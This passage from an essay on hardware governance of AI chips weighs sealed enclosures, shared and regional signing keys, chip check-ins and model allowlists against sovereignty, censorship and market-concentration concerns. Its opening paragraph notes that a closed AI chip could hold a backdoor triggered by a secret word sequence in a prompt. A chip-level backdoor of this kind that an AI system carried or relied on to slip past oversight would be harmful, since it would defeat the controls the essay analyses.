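Petrie and colleagues want every country to be able to examine the open-source guarantee processor in the sealed enclosure they propose. They also keep the tamper response separate from that processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. But the AI chip inside the enclosure could be a closed design. The guarantee processor could block an obvious shutdown command, but a backdoor in that chip might respond to a secret pattern in ordinary data, such as a sequence of words in a prompt.

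An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all parties to be satisfied with how the enclosures and guarantee processors are made. That is a smaller demand than opening up production of the AI chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Chinese inspectors are unlikely to be allowed to watch a Taiwanese production line. They could dismantle finished devices instead, but they would need a better way to confirm that a chip matches its published design.

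Sharing the signing key among several countries, under the earlier rule that three of five signers must agree, makes theft much harder but is less helpful against a veto. Suppose the United States and two allies hold three of the five keys, and China and a friendly country hold the other two. The American side could approve its models without China, but China would need a signature from the American side to approve its own.

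Local signing removes that problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (a group of Southeast Asian countries) or Mercosur (a South American trade bloc) carry out attestation, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. For these authorities to be independent, the chips would have to accept their keys directly. If an American root key certified the regional keys, as Mozilla's root key does for its daily key, the US government could regain its veto by letting a region's certificate expire. However, independent authorities could also approve models that the rest of the world considers dangerous.

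If chips only report what they run, a rival can't use them to block a country's computing. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes requiring both signed records of large training runs and regular check-ins with a licensing or oversight authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities, so the authority could slow every chip in a country by refusing to accept that country's check-ins.

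Reporting may not satisfy China either, since its regulator complained about tracking as well as remote shutdown. Rival governments would probably be most willing to accept openly designed hardware combined with the arrangement described earlier, in which each approves its own models while the other watches. But neither could then stop the other from approving a dangerous model.

An agreement is also getting harder to reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to this kind of governance. It warns that the dominance of a few companies in chip production is coming to an end, and that the necessary research could take as long as that dominance lasts. A country that can make good enough chips at home has little reason to accept chips with foreign restrictions.

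### Objections at home

People can have the same fears about their own government. They may suspect it of hiding surveillance in a chip, resent its power to refuse a model, or worry that a hacker will take over the system. Open designs and shared keys would help these people as much as they would help a foreign country, but local signing wouldn't, because the local authority is the one they fear.

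A government could use a domestic veto for censorship. People ask models about politics, religion and medicine, and officials could call an unwelcome answer a safety failure. An allowlist makes this easier than a blocklist, because officials can suppress a model by leaving its application unprocessed, whereas blocking it requires a decision that the developer can challenge.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger by allowing refusals only for tested abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. They could also set deadlines, require published reasons and let developers appeal to a court. These measures would offer substantial protection only in countries with independent courts.

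An allowlist could also concentrate the market. At the $8,000 per review assumed earlier, a startup that released 50 versions of its model in a year would pay $400,000. A large company could easily afford that, and could lobby for tests that its own models already passed. Public funding for reviews would help small developers with the fees, but they would still face the delays.

Another objection is that owners wouldn't fully control their own chips. Rohlf compares hardware controls on AI to digital rights management, and Nvidia makes the same complaint with its parking brake analogy. Few owners mind that many color copiers won't copy banknotes, because they can still copy practically anything else. A model allowlist is more restrictive, like a copier that accepts only documents the government has approved.

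Defenders of an allowlist can answer that a copier can't do nearly as much damage as a model that helps criminals break into banks. In 2024, Rohlf wrote that people mostly assumed, without supporting data, that large models were unsafe. The evidence on hacking is much stronger now, and includes exploits built by Zhipu's open model.

That level of danger could justify limiting what people do with their own chips, but only if the limit reduces the danger. Restricting a model that also runs on an old desktop computer mainly affects people who obey the law, so the argument weakens as smaller models catch up. Lawmakers could therefore require the authority to sign a refused model after, say, two years, unless it could show that running the model on restricted chips would still add to the danger.
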